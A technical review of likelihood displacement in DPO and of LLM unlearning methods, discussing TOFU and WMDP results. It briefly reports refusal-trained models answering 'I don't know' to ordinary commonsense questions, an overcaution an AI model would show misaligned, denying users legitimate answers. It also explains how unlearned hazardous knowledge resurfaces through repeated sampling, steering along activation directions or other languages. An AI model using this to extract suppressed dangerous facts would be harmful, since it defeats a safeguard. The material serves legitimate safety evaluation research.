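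Similar pairs are not always harmful. In *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), DPO on randomly chosen pairs lowered accuracy on MATH by 0.8 to 1.1 points in three families of 1.5-billion-parameter models, while slightly raising it on GSM8K. Using hard negatives instead, which are wrong solutions that are hard to tell from right ones, improved both scores. A near-miss solution may closely resemble the correct one, but it contains the error that the model needs to avoid, whereas two refusals have no important difference.

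Pairs that differ only in length are closer to the case of two refusals. *ChainPrune* (2026) examines training models to be less long-winded by using the shorter of two chains of reasoning as the preferred answer. Reasoning performance declined under both DPO and SimPO, another margin-based method, and the paper links the decline to gradient entanglement. The theory gives another reason to expect problems here, because a longer dispreferred answer tends to have the larger gradient.

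DPO can also make reasoning more reliable. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares it with SFT in models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters that solve logic problems with the help of an automatic checker. DPO did better at every size, mainly because it solved problems more consistently. At 4 billion parameters, both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once; DPO alone solved another 25, and SFT alone another 8. Here, DPO seems to have moved probability towards correct solutions that the model could already find.

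Preference training can make a model more accurate but worse at catching its own errors. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3.5 points to 86.6%, but when the model checked its own work, it flagged only 44.7% of its errors, down from 67.8%. These figures imply that unflagged wrong answers rose from about 5.4% to 7.4% of all problems. The paper suggests that preference training made the model more confident. That would fit a more peaked distribution, but the accuracy figures alone can't show that there was one.

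*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that the corresponding problem in reinforcement learning, lazy displacement, occurs frequently in GRPO and similar methods. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) connects it to the collapse of training in models that use search tools. According to its theorem, wrong answers hold down the probability of right ones more when the two have similar internal vectors or when the model already gives the wrong answers a low probability. Training only on right answers would remove this effect, but Ren cautions against it because penalising wrong answers also helps a model to reason robustly and to generalise.

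## Does the same effect appear in unlearning?

Unlearning also moves probability to answers that nobody chose, and some of those answers contain the information that developers wanted to remove. But most unlearning methods have no preferred response, so likelihood displacement in the strict sense can occur only when developers use DPO for unlearning, with a reply such as "I don't know" as the preferred response. For gradient ascent and NPO, researchers can only look for similar effects.

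### What could count as the same effect

Three side effects of gradient ascent and NPO resemble displacement in different ways.

| Side effect | Where the probability goes | Resemblance to displacement |
|---|---|---|
| The answer survives in other words | Paraphrases of the target | Responses outside the training data gain |
| Retained answers become less likely | Other answers to retain-set prompts | Responses that the developers want to keep lose |
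| The output collapses | Repeated or random tokens | Responses that nobody wants gain |

Moving probability to paraphrases of the preferred answer is harmless in preference training, but unlearning has failed if it moves probability to paraphrases of the target. Collapse also needs separate treatment in unlearning. The definition of displacement excludes failed training runs by requiring the loss to fall, but this doesn't exclude collapse under gradient ascent, where the loss keeps falling while the model breaks down.

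Like the DPO loss, the forget loss does not determine how a model behaves. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) used several methods to make a small network forget one class of handwritten digits, and matched each method's forget loss to that of a retrained model. The resulting models still differed widely in their predictions for the forgotten digits, and all of them could differ substantially from the retrained model.

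### Pushing down a memorised answer

The earlier four-token example can also represent a memorised fact, where the token with a probability of 0.70 is the target and the runner-up, at 0.20, is a synonym. One gradient ascent step of size 1 lowers the target's probability by 0.105, and about three-quarters of that goes to the synonym.

A memorised target starts with a much higher probability than an unlikely token, so lowering it at first raises the probability of every other token. If training continues, the target becomes an unlikely token too, as the table shows.

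| Steps | Target | Synonym | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.593 | 0.154 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.899 | 0.079 | 0.005 |

After the third step, the third and fourth tokens also start to lose probability, which shifts to the synonym. By the fifth step, the model has almost stopped producing the target and gives the synonym nine times out of ten.

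*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) reaches a milder version of this result by assuming that only the target's logit falls. The ratios between the other tokens then stay fixed, and as the target disappears, the runner-up's probability approaches

$$p_s'=\frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

where $p_t$ and $p_s$ are the initial probabilities of the target and the runner-up. In the example this gives $0.20/0.30$, or 0.67. The table shows a higher figure because the squeezing effect adds to the synonym's gain. Both calculations predict that a synonym will replace the target if it was the runner-up. They say nothing about meaning, so if the runner-up were a wrong answer, the wrong answer would take over.

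NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent on any one example. Zhang and colleagues show that its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$w=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the target becomes less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a sentence whose log probability has fallen by 50 has a weight of about 0.013. NPO would therefore move the four tokens through much the same sequence of probabilities and slow down along the way.

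The example keeps the hidden embedding fixed and covers a single position. In a real model, training also changes the embedding, and the target is usually a whole sentence, so we have to measure whether a paraphrase becomes more or less likely.

### The answer survives in other words

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li and colleagues used NPO on Llama 3.2 1B to remove a tenth of the fictitious authors in TOFU, including one called Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The original model said she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, it answered, "She mainly writes in English."

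The model appeared to have forgotten the original sentence when judged by the usual scores. The sentence's probability fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with the model's answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20. TOFU's probability score is an average per token, so the drop for the whole sentence is even larger. If the sentence had 20 tokens, its probability would fall from about 0.67 to about $10^{-24}$. Li and colleagues call such cases spurious unlearning because the exact text is gone but the information remains.

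This happens partly because NPO lowers the probability of each target token given the target words before it. An answer that opens with "She" differs from the target at the first word, so training against "English" affects that answer only to the extent that the network processes the two unfinished sentences alike.

The example is weak evidence by itself, because English is a natural guess for an author's language and a model that had never read about Hsiao Yun-Hwa might give the same answer. Testing whether the pattern was general requires many answers and a retrained model for comparison, and Li and colleagues used both in a second experiment.

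They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, to collect alternative answers to the forget-set questions from the original model. They ranked these answers by probability and split them into the top 20%, the next 40% and the remaining 40%. A judge model then rated how close each answer was in meaning to the target. The top 20% were the closest. Answers from the model unlearned with NPO were almost as close as the top 20% and closer than the middle group, while the retrained model's answers were considerably further away.

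Li and colleagues also tracked the log probabilities of the groups during unlearning. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the log probability of the most likely group rose at first as that of the targets fell. This rise lasted under NPO but later disappeared under gradient ascent as the model broke down.

This experiment is the best evidence that unlearning can move probability to restatements of its target. The paraphrases became more likely, at least at first, even though training on shared parameters could have made them less likely along with the original sentence. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the squeezing effect, but the measurements don't show that this was the cause, because likely alternatives would also gain probability if only the target's logits fell. The measurements also don't show how much of the lost probability went to the paraphrases, since beam search finds only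 a small sample of the possible answers.

NPO does not always behave this way. In samples that Zhang and colleagues show, Llama-2-7B trained with NPO and a retain term produced fluent sentences that followed the original pattern but stated wrong facts, which is close to what a retrained model would do. The two groups used different models, and Zhang and colleagues present selected samples, whereas Li and colleagues rated many answers. Both outcomes fit the four-token example, in which the probability moves to the runner-up whether it is right or wrong.

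Spurious unlearning may also be a stage that models pass through. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examines models whose parameters lie on a straight line between the original model's and the unlearned model's. Along the line from the original model to the unlearned one, word overlap with the target improves early and smoothly, while forget quality, a statistical comparison with a retrained model, improves only later. The paper describes this as suppression first and unlearning later. However, training does not follow a straight line, so the order could differ in a real run.

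### From the runner-up to nonsense

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage "probability seesaw" that may occur during unlearning. First, the target token's probability falls and another likely token, which may still reveal the sensitive fact, takes its place. As unlearning continues, that token's probability falls too, and the probability scatters over random tokens.

They based this account on the five most likely next tokens in models that had unlearned private details from KnowUnDo, a dataset of questions about sensitive content. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B gave several tokens a substantial probability. After NPO, the second most likely token had become the most likely. After gradient ascent, the top tokens were random. The two stages therefore come from two models trained with different methods. The sequence is plausible, and it matches the early rise and later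 collapse that Li and colleagues saw under gradient ascent, but snapshots of a single run would be better evidence.

Gemma-2-2B started with nearly all its probability on the target and had no strong runner-up. Unlearning flattened its distribution, spreading the probability over random tokens without the intermediate stage. This is compatible with Ren and Sutherland's finding that squeezing is stronger when the distribution is peaked, because their finding concerns an unlikely token that training pushes down while the peak is elsewhere, whereas here the target is the peak. If the target has a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens have 0.01 each, lowering the target's probability raises the other three equally.

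The second stage does not appear in the four-token example, where the synonym's probability keeps rising, so it must come from something the example leaves out. One candidate is the hidden embedding, which every position shares and which gradient ascent keeps moving after the target has gone. Another is the effect of other sentences in the forget set, some of which may contain the synonym. Li and colleagues point to the gradient itself, which puts too much weight on text the model has already forgotten. In their example, a model asked about the professions of an author's parents repeated the word "always" endlessly.

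Zhang and colleagues proved a related result for a simple classifier whose training examples barely overlap. The parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. They saw the difference on TOFU when they removed 1% of the authors. Gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply, whereas NPO stayed stable for much longer.

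Models trained with NPO can still end up producing nonsense. The table gives some of Xu and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B on KnowUnDo. They tried two retain terms, one that rewards a high likelihood for the retained answers and one that keeps the model's predictions on retained questions close to what they were before unlearning. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Facts forgotten | Fluency, forget set | Facts retained | Fluency, retain set |
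|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2% | 4.90 | 98% | 4.99 |
| Gradient ascent, likelihood term | 100% | 1.01 | 6% | 1.39 |
| NPO, likelihood term | 99% | 1.12 | 45% | 3.76 |
| NPO, prediction term | 82% | 4.65 | 35% | 4.75 |

The forgetting metric gives full credit to any answer that omits the key details, even if the model only repeats one word. With the likelihood term, NPO damaged the answers to forget-set questions almost as badly as gradient ascent did. With the prediction term, it produced fluent text but lost even more of the facts it should have kept. A model can therefore have either collapse or loss of retained knowledge without much of the other.

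### When retained answers lose probability

The loss of retained answers is closest to displacement in its cause. Write $g_f$ for the gradient of the log probability of a forget-set answer and $g_r$ for that of a retain-set answer. One step of GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with a retain term of weight $\lambda$, changes the two log probabilities by about

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_r)\approx\eta\left(\lambda\lVert g_r\rVert^2-\langle g_r,g_f\rangle\right)$$

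$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x_f)\approx\eta\left(\lambda\langle g_r,g_f\rangle-\lVert g_f\rVert^2\right)$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, these are the equations for a preference pair, with the retained answer in place of the preferred one. The loss is the log probability of the forget-set answer minus that of the retained answer, which is the negative of a margin between answers to two different prompts. It therefore has the same weakness as the preference loss, because it does not change if both log probabilities fall by 10. Without a retain term, $\lambda$ is zero and nothing raises the probability of the retained answer, so any positive inner product makes that answer less likely.

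The gradients overlap partly because a forget set contains a lot of ordinary language. Only a few words in the sentence about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's books carry the fact, but gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in the sentence. Sentences about other authors use the same phrases, so they become less likely too, just as shared endings lower the probability of a preferred answer in DPO.

The danger should grow during training. A memorised token with a probability of 0.98 has a gradient of 0.02 on its own logit, so the first updates are small. Once its probability falls to 0.06, the gradient is 0.94, or 47 times as large. The retained answers are still likely, so their gradients are small and training pushes their probabilities up only weakly. NPO's weight counteracts the growth in the memorised token's gradient, which may be why NPO usually preserves more than gradient ascent does.

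The two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so pushing one down frees probability that the other can gain. In unlearning, the forget-set answer and the retained answer belong to different prompts. The probabilities for each prompt sum to one separately, so suppressing the forget-set answer frees no probability for the retained answer. Any probability the retained answer loses goes to other answers to its own prompt, which might be acceptable rewordings or might be wrong.

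Training on retained examples can also interfere with forgetting. According to *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), a training step on a retained example makes a forget-set answer more likely again if the two examples' gradients have a positive inner product. The paper links the same inner product to the minimum loss of retained performance required for a given amount of forgetting.

Some of this conflict comes from the data, so no choice of loss can remove it. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) consider forget sets chosen at random. A model retrained without those examples would do about as well on them as on new data, because it learns the same general patterns from the rest. Pushing performance on them below that level therefore also harms performance on new data. For logistic regression, they show that combining ascent on the forget set with descent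 on the retain set can produce a model further from the retrained one than the original was.

For linear regression, Zhao and colleagues derive the exact damage. Their formula uses two quantities, computed from the retained data. Self-leverage measures how distinctive the forget-set examples are, and cross-leverage measures how strongly changes aimed at them carry over to retained predictions. With a single forget-set example, the error that GradDiff adds to a retained prediction, compared with retraining, is

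$$\frac{\rho\,c\,e}{1-\rho\,u}$$

Here $\rho$ is the weight of the ascent term, $e$ is the retrained model's error on the forget-set example, and $u$ and $c$ are the self-leverage and cross-leverage, each divided by the number of training examples. If $u$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.1, an ascent weight of 1 adds an error of $0.2e$, and a weight of 1.8 adds $1.8e$, nine times as much. At a weight of 2 the denominator reaches zero and the loss no longer has a minimum. If the cross-leverage is zero, retained predictions do not change, however strong the ascent.

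The formula is exact only for linear models and relies on a local approximation for neural networks. It still separates two causes that the one-step equations combine: how far the forget-set outputs overshoot, and how much of that overshoot carries over to the retained outputs.

Retain terms can improve forgetting as well as preserve general ability. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 with NPO, the model kept more of its general ability, and its answers to forget-set questions resembled the retrained model's more closely. They suggest that the retain term preserved sentence patterns while NPO removed the facts. Forgetting became worse again as the weight rose from 2 to 5.

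### DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer

Developers can use DPO to replace a memorised answer with a refusal, making "I don't know" the preferred response. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) writes out the loss and labels its first term as increasing the likelihood of "I don't know". But lowering a DPO loss guarantees only a wider margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so "I don't know" could still become less likely.

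The one-step equations suggest that the refusal's probability will rise at first. A preferred response can lose probability only if the dispreferred one has the longer gradient. Here the dispreferred response is a memorised answer, whose gradient starts very short, while "I don't know" starts out unlikely and so has a long gradient. The memorised answer may have the longer gradient later, once the model has learned the refusal and the answer has become improbable. A refusal also shares few words with a biographical fact, which should limit the overlap between their gradients. Since the refusal starts with such a low probability, it will probably finish higher than it began even if it dips on the way.

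That makes the strict definition a weak test in this setting. A refusal could become a thousand times more likely and still be rare, with most of the target's lost probability going to other responses. Results in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) hint at this. The paper trained Llama-2-7B on TOFU with DPO, "I don't know" answers and a retain term. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the answers to forget-set questions were sensible and consistent with the question. The score was 1.0, the maximum, when the model had to forget 1% of TOFU's authors, but about 0.65 at 5% and 10%, so roughly a third of those answers failed. The judge evidently accepted refusals at 1%, which suggests that many of the failures were neither refusals nor the original answers.

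The scores in that comparison do not include the log probability of "I don't know", so they cannot show whether displacement occurred. Mekala and colleagues argue that the answers were poor because the refusals were unlike anything the model would have generated, so training on them forced large changes to its parameters. This is a problem of off-policy data, but here the off-policy response is the preferred one rather than the dispreferred one.

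Unlearning can also cause the opposite problem, in which the refusal becomes too likely. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with DPO or with supervised training on refusals answered "I don't know" even to commonsense questions. The same preferred answer appears in every pair, so the updates for different prompts reinforce one another and probably affect questions outside the forget set. A model retrained without the forget set would still answer such questions correctly, and would often produce fluent guesses about the authors in that set.

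The damage DPO does depends heavily on the training settings. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO with a retain term left a general utility score of 0.58 after forgetting 1% of TOFU, but only 0.02 at 5% and 0.05 at 10%. Mekala and colleagues obtained 0.52, 0.61 and 0.59, close to the model's score of 0.62 before unlearning. They searched for the settings that best balanced forgetting and utility, while the scores of 0.02 and 0.05 come from the epoch with the most forgetting. A near-total loss of utility is therefore avoidable, but a developer who measures only forgetting may select a model with almost no utility left.

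Even when DPO suppresses a fact in one language, the model can still state it in another. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into four languages and trained models to refuse questions about 1% of the authors in the dataset. They scored answers by whether they meant the same as the true answer, so a paraphrase counted as a leak. When Qwen2.5-7B had learned the facts in English and unlearned them in English, its score on English questions fell from 93 to 3. When it unlearned the German versions instead, its score on English questions fell by only 17 points, and with the Chinese versions it fell by 7.

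Xiang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activations before and after unlearning and extracted a single direction that captured the change. Steering the unlearned model along this direction while it answered, with no further training, restored about half of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B. This shows that DPO had mostly blocked the model's access to the stored facts. The recovery is not evidence that paraphrases had become more likely, because when asked ordinary questions in English, the model no longer gave the fact in any wording that the score could detect.

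## What happens when the target is hazardous knowledge?

When developers use NPO to remove hazardous knowledge, the model tends to answer dangerous questions with nonsense rather than paraphrases of the dangerous answer. After RMU, sampling many responses can still produce correct answers. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports both findings for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters. The evidence is thin because research on hazardous knowledge mostly measures multiple-choice accuracy, which reveals little about which responses become more likely after unlearning.

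### A capability instead of a sentence

In TOFU, a fact about a fictitious author appears in a few training sentences, and those sentences make up the forget set. But a model learns hazardous knowledge, such as facts about dangerous pathogens, from many papers, textbooks and web pages, most of which also contain ordinary science. Developers can collect only a sample of these documents and hope that unlearning them also affects what the model knows about the rest of the subject.

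The training material also differs in form from the test, because the WMDP forget sets are plain documents and the test consists of questions. For cybersecurity, *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,000 documents of about 8,000 tokens each. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that DPO does not apply to such data because it needs prompts and responses. Likelihood displacement in the strict sense therefore cannot occur in the standard WMDP setting.

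The test questions are not in the forget set, so gradient ascent on a document can affect their answers only through overlapping gradients, and it can affect answers to harmless biology questions in the same way. In TOFU, this spillover is mostly an unwanted side effect, but here the method depends on it. Developers need a large effect on dangerous questions and a small one on harmless science, although both use the same vocabulary and concepts. A retain set can protect harmless science only if it contains some, and the encyclopaedia text that WMDP experiments often use contains little at a specialist level.

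A dangerous question may also have several correct answers. If training makes one harmful method less likely, the model's next most likely answer could be another method that works equally well. This would be the unlearning counterpart of catastrophic displacement, and it would go undetected if outputs were compared only with the wording of the original answer.

Finally, there is normally no model retrained without the hazardous documents to compare with. Such a model could still infer some of the answers from ordinary biology and computing, so its accuracy might be well above the 25% expected by chance. Successful unlearning would therefore not necessarily produce a score of 25%.

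### Accuracy before and after unlearning

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25. Researchers usually count whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

The table shows results for Zephyr-7B from Li and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues found that probability moved to paraphrases on TOFU. MMLU, the test of general knowledge, also has four options per question.

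| Method | Biology, Li | Cybersecurity, Li | MMLU, Li | Biology, Wang | Cybersecurity, Wang | MMLU, Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GradDiff | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| RMU | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Li and colleagues found that all three methods bring the biology score close to chance, and that RMU preserves much more general knowledge than the other two. Wang and colleagues found that NPO and RMU leave much of the biology score intact. GradDiff removes it but also reduces the MMLU score almost to chance, so the resulting model can hardly answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. Wang and colleagues conclude that low WMDP accuracy alone is not enough to show selective forgetting.

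Differences in training settings probably explain much of the disagreement, since both groups started from the same model. Each score is one point on a trade-off between forgetting and general ability, and each group ran these methods as baselines for its own new method. The outcome also varies with the model. With the smaller Phi-1.5B, Wang and colleagues found that NPO lowered biology accuracy only from 0.53 to 0.51.

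An average over MMLU can also hide damage to harmless science. The test covers 57 subjects, from law to virology. If scores on five of them fell from 0.58 to 0.25 and the rest stayed the same, the average would drop by only about 0.03, which is RMU's entire loss in the results of Li and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found that RMU's score dropped by 0.18 on MMLU topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. This is consistent with the damage being concentrated near the target, although the different training settings could also explain the larger drop.

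### Why accuracy near 25% leaves the question open

Accuracy depends only on which of the four letters is most likely. The table gives five possible sets of next-token probabilities for one question.

| Pattern | Right letter | Top wrong letter | Other two letters together | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer first | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Near-random guess | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
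| Confident wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Right answer a close second | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Nonsense | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.995 |

Each of the last four patterns is scored as one wrong answer, even though in one the model has almost kept the answer and in another it has nearly stopped producing answers at all. Across the whole benchmark, any of them could accompany an accuracy of 25% if the right letter happens to come first on a quarter of the questions. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) found that NPO models with near-chance biology scores often still ranked the right option highest among the remaining options once their first choice was excluded.

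Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, used a language model to turn the WMDP cybersecurity documents into questions with free-text answers, and then applied several unlearning methods to Gemma 2 9B. Besides accuracy, they measured cross-entropy, the average negative log probability per token, for both the answers the model should forget and harmless answers about general computing. A rise in cross-entropy means that the answers became less likely.

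| Method | Change in WMDP accuracy | Change in cross-entropy, forget answers | Change in cross-entropy, harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | −1.1 points | +35.5 | +1.9 |
| RMU | −24.0 points | +1.7 | 0.0 |

GradDiff made the forget answers extremely unlikely but hardly affected the model's choice between multiple-choice options. RMU reduced the probability of each token in those answers only to about a fifth of its earlier value, yet multiple-choice accuracy dropped by 24 points. How much a method suppresses the text of an answer therefore does not reliably indicate how much it affects the model's ability to choose that answer from a list.

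The last column is one of the few direct measurements of what happens to harmless knowledge near the target. Under GradDiff, each token of the harmless computing answers became about a seventh as likely on average, a loss that overlapping gradients would produce. RMU caused no measurable loss. However, Easley and Farquhar ended a run once cross-entropy on the harmless answers passed 3, the point at which the output stopped being fully coherent, so the GradDiff run may have ended before accuracy could fall. The spillover could also be larger for knowledge closer to the target than general computing, such as defensive security work.

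Cross-entropy on fixed answers does not measure the probability of paraphrases. Li and colleagues tracked paraphrases on TOFU, but their main WMDP results are accuracy scores. A similar experiment on WMDP would need to track the probability of restatements of the correct answer, other dangerous answers and harmless answers on related topics. Unless it included a model retrained without the hazardous data, the experiment could show which answers became more likely but not how likely each should be.

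### A fifth option

Reisizadeh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on where probability goes in WMDP. They added a fifth option to the biology questions, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and scored each option by the probability of its text instead of its letter. The table shows how often Zephyr-7B chose each option.

| Model | Each of the four original options | "Sorry, I don't know the answer" |
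|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19.6% to 23.3% | 12.4% |
| After NPO | 0.9% to 2.4% | 94.2% |
| After RMU | 8.6% to 10.0% | 62.5% |

NPO made all four original options less likely relative to the new sentence, which suggests that it suppressed technical biology text in general. If NPO had only moved probability from the right option to a wrong one, the wrong options would have beaten the new sentence far more often. RMU had the same effect as NPO, but to a lesser degree.

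The scoring method can produce these figures even if unlearning did not teach the model to admit ignorance. Suppose an original option has five tokens with an average log probability of −2, for a total of −10, and the new sentence has a total of −10.5. The original option scores slightly higher. If unlearning lowers the log probability of every technical token by 1, the option's total falls to −15 and the sentence now scores higher, although its own probability is still only about 0.00003. A small shift of this kind across the benchmark could make the sentence the usual choice instead of a rare one.

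The sentence also has an advantage because it is a stock phrase. After "Sorry, I don't", the remaining words are easy to predict no matter how little biology the model still knows. The test therefore shows which of five texts is the most likely, but not how much probability any of them gained. The size of the jump probably overstates the move towards refusal.

Two controls would help. The first would replace the refusal with an equally fluent but irrelevant sentence. If the model chose that sentence about as often as the refusal, the result would reflect the refusal's fluency, not its admission of ignorance. The second would repeat the test on harmless biology questions to find out whether the model had come to avoid all technical answers or only dangerous ones.

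### What the models write

Reisizadeh and colleagues also asked WMDP questions without options and sampled 200 responses to each. If refusals had gained most of the probability, the NPO model should often have refused, but it produced gibberish. In one example it replaced technical terms with strings of slashes and asterisks, and in another it drifted from a biology question into a request for a product description of a kitchen appliance. The prompts in the two tests differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it supports the view that the model chose the fifth option mainly because the other four had become so unlikely.

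Reisizadeh and colleagues call this over-forgetting, although they also describe NPO as a robust unlearning method on WMDP. Both descriptions are defensible. Gibberish reveals nothing dangerous, so a developer might accept it as the response to a dangerous request. But a model without the hazardous knowledge would normally write a fluent answer, even if it was wrong. The main danger of collapse is that it may spread to questions from students, doctors and security staff. The fall in MMLU under NPO suggests the damage extends beyond the target.

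The result differs from what Li and colleagues found on TOFU, where a model unlearned with NPO often restated the fact. The forget data may explain part of the difference. A TOFU answer is one sentence, while a WMDP document contains thousands of tokens, and NPO lowers the probability of all of them, including ordinary words. The strength of the training and of any retain term matters too. None of the work discussed here varies these factors separately on the same model, so the explanation is a guess.

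RMU behaved differently. Reisizadeh and colleagues used a second language model to grade each response by how far it supported the correct answer or gave relevant knowledge. They found almost no leakage with settings that nearly always pick the most likely token. With unrestricted sampling, leak@k, the expected grade of the most revealing of $k$ responses, rose clearly as $k$ increased. In one case the RMU model chose a wrong option, but its written explanation still contained information that unlearning was supposed to remove.

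Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the sampling setting top-p influenced leakage more than temperature did. Top-p restricts the choice at each step to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share, while temperature makes the probabilities flatter or more peaked. At a top-p of 0.2, a revealing token that is not near the top of the list can never appear. The finding suggests that the revealing answers were often somewhere below the most likely response, where a test that takes only the top token would miss them.

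Repeated sampling also finds right answers by luck. On a four-option question, eight random guesses will include the right answer at least once with probability $1-0.75^8$, or 90%. The rise in RMU's multiple-choice score with more samples is therefore weak evidence of remaining knowledge. The free-text results are better evidence, but they have no retrained model as a baseline. On TOFU, which has one, the retrained model still gave the right answer at least once in 128 attempts for about 62% of the questions. The middle grade for WMDP also covers relevant knowledge that does not directly support the correct answer, so some of the leakage may be ordinary biology knowledge.

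By the same reasoning, the NPO model was not guessing at random. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at about 26% no matter how many samples Reisizadeh and colleagues drew, whereas a random guesser's would have climbed towards 100%. This is consistent with a model that repeats the same choice regardless of the settings, or that has stopped making a meaningful choice.

Leakage after RMU shows that correct answers kept some probability, but they may still have become less likely than before, so leakage does not show displacement. RMU also does not guarantee readable text. Easley and Farquhar report that the model's answers to questions from the forget set after RMU often contained nonsense strings, such as sentences that repeat the word "of".

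### How well does WMDP measure hazardous knowledge?

These results also depend on whether the benchmark's questions test what the forget documents contain. To check this, Hu and colleagues searched the forget documents for longer words from each correct answer. They found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

Even these matches can be accidental. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity questions with a match, and in four of them the document used the same word in an unrelated sense. They estimate that the documents could teach the answers to only about 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Some questions require the model to work through a piece of code, which takes general skill rather than a memorised fact. In their view, the cybersecurity part measures a model's ability in the field, and a method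 can lower the score by disrupting that ability as well as by removing knowledge.

The estimate is uncertain because it rests on one genuine match out of five, so the true share of genuine matches could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The search also misses shorter words and knowledge that a document expresses in other terms, and Hu and colleagues did not inspect the biology matches in the same way. They have a reason to favour this conclusion, because their own unlearning method lowered the cybersecurity score by only 3 to 5 points. Their basic criticism is still sound. If the documents do not contain an answer, a fall in its probability must come from spillover, which can also reach harmless knowledge.

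Some of the questions are also harmless. Easley and Farquhar read 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. Most of these were basic questions about everyday computing, and a model that had forgotten only dangerous material should still answer many of them correctly. The lowest accuracy one should then aim for is

$$\frac{0.25\times108+0.58\times20}{128}\approx0.30$$

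This assumes that the model scores at chance on the 108 dangerous questions and matches Gemma 2 9B's original overall accuracy of 0.58 on the harmless ones. If the model answered all the harmless questions correctly, the figure would be 0.37.

Zephyr-7B starts from a cybersecurity accuracy of about 0.45, so the same calculation gives a floor of about 0.28. In the results of Li and colleagues, GradDiff scored 0.28 and RMU 0.27. Scores this low may mean that the model has also lost some basic computing knowledge, although they look almost ideal if the target is 0.25. The difference is small, and only two researchers judged which questions are harmless, but it is enough to show that a lower score is not always better.

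WMDP is still useful. If one model scores 0.64 on the biology questions and another scores 0.27 but can still answer questions on other subjects, the first clearly has more of the relevant knowledge. But the benchmark has always been a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and it is poorly suited to tracing where probability moves.

### Leaving the material out of training

Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the data before they train a model. If the filter works, the result is the retrained model that unlearning is meant to imitate. The model never learns the dangerous answers, so no later training has to lower their probability and displacement does not arise. It would respond to a dangerous question with whatever answer its other knowledge made most likely, which might well be fluent and wrong. However, developers must choose the filter before an expensive training run, and correcting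 a mistake could mean repeating the run. They can apply unlearning to a finished model. Filtering also has an overlap problem, because a narrow filter misses dangerous material and a broad one removes harmless science that uses the same terms. The analysis by Hu and colleagues suggests that leaving out only the WMDP cybersecurity documents would change the benchmark score little, since most of the questions seem to draw on other sources or on general skill. A filter would have to cover the whole subject, and it could not remove a model's ability to work out an answer from harmless facts.

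## How can the shift be measured?

Developers can detect a fall in the preferred answer's probability with almost no effort. Finding out which answers became more likely takes more work, because they have to generate answers and judge them. For unlearning, they would ideally also train a second model for comparison.

### Logging both log probabilities

The DPO loss needs the log probabilities of both answers at every step, so recording them separately adds almost no computation to training. Recording only the margin can hide a model's deterioration. In the GPT-2 experiment from *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, the margin kept growing while the preferred answers became less likely.

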